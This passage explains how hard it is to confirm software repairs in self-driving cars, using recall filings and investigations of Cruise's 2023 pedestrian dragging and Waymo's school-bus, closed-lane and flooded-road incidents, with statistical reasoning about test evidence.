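To find out whether the new controller beats the old one, an engineer should run both on the same fresh inputs. Suppose the old one fails 30 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 20, because the repair fixed 25 tests and broke 15. If neither controller were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time by chance, so the lower failure count is only weak evidence of improvement. The engineer should also examine the 15 regressions, since some may be worse than the failures they replaced.

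### The Cruise collision

For vehicles on public roads, the public record consists mostly of recall filings and investigators' reports. When a company recalls self-driving cars, it usually sends out new software or restricts where the cars may drive, and rarely brings them into a garage. It also files a description of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

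On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. It told NHTSA that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. It updated the software to keep the car stationary in such cases. The engineering consultancy Exponent later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. This narrows the fault to one classification by one component, though not to particular weights.

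Ordinary driving could hardly have confirmed the repair. Cruise estimated that under the old software, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that the new rate was below one in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without such a crash. Engineers therefore have to recreate the collision in simulation and vary details such as the pedestrian's position or the angle of impact.

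The roads never gave an answer. Cruise had already suspended driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report that a self-driving Waymo car had passed such a bus in Atlanta on 22 September.

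Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others on the road. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

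This was a regression, in the sense used for controllers. Waymo says the feature already existed but caused this behaviour only after the change to prediction. The second check could have caught it only if the test suite included a car waiting long enough beside a stopped bus. Both parts could have looked correct when tested separately.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and wrote a fix that prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. After what the filing calls "successful validation", Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. The company counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

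Violations continued after the update:

- On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents listed by the Austin school district and whether it had made a suitable fix, as Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, records.
- By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to a district spokesman quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*.
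- By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24, as reported by Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
- Federal investigators later added an incident on 25 March to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

The counts do not match exactly because Waymo counted only the 12 citations it linked to this one behaviour. The others may have had different causes, in which case a fix for the first cause would not have stopped them.

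### The same failure with a different cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported such a cause in its preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the update (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody crashed.

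The December remedy might have worked as intended here. The car stopped, and nothing in the preliminary account suggests that it left because its software had classified it as blocking the bus. It left after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Re-running the autumn failures would not have exposed this problem unless the tests also simulated the assistant's mistakes. A repair could make the car ignore such an answer when its own cameras show a bus with flashing lights. That would mean changing how the system weighs advice, but possibly not the network that recognises buses.

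In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that the recall did not fully fix the problem. He is right in the sense that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall, but it is less clear whether the particular fault Waymo described came back. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

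Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, their rate may have fallen. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 25 in the nine months of school after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. Calculating the real change requires the date of each incident and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing keeps the total count of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March. Without the number of bus encounters, the rule of three cannot turn Waymo's claim into a bound on the rate. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

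### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a stronger case of repairs that did not hold, because incidents resumed after more than one attempt to stop them. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in July 2026. The later rows come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

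| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramp | Restrictions on freeway driving, then better awareness of planned closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco | New restrictions, then a software update on all driverless vehicles by 29 June |
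| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |

California's regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

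The July filing gives two possible reasons for the earlier incidents. The cars may have failed to recognise a construction zone, or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The remedy addressed both, and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo separately improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. Changing so much at once is sensible when safety is at stake, but then it is hard to tell which change helped, or which fell short when the incidents resumed.

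The later incidents do not prove that the same fault survived. The November recall covers two generations of Waymo's system, while the July one covered only the older, and "closed lanes" may include situations that the first remedy was not meant to handle. Still, the three entries on 9 November were into lanes marked with cones, only three days after an update aimed at this kind of situation. The fourth check, a search for new violations near the old ones, would have concentrated on such scenes.

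The seven incidents on one day in May also show a problem with counting vehicle tests. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so seven failures there may be one fault seen seven times. Similarly, a thousand cars that pass one closure safely provide much less evidence than a thousand cars that pass different closures, and treating the passes at one closure as independent tests would make the bound look far tighter than it is.

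### What the filings leave out

A recall filing gives the maker's description of the defect, the number of vehicles, a short history and a remedy. Readers can use it to check dates and to see whether similar incidents followed, but not to tell what the maker repaired inside the software.

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the filings on school buses, construction zones and flooded roads. The school-bus filing explains the mechanism elsewhere, but lists the component only as the software of the fifth-generation driving system. An outside engineer cannot tell whether Waymo retrained a network, added a rule or changed a setting. The filing also does not give the number of tests, any regression results or the safety rate before and after the change.

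The flooded-road case narrows the fault down a little, because the failure came after the car detected the hazard, in its choice of response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a car that may slow but not stop after detecting such a lane.

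Waymo's interim remedy kept the cars away from places and weather where they might meet such floods. This makes failures less likely but doesn't change how a car would behave if it met a flood. It also makes the later record harder to interpret, since a month without incidents may only mean that the cars never came near deep water. NHTSA asked Waymo to amend the filing because it lacked the required description of the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.
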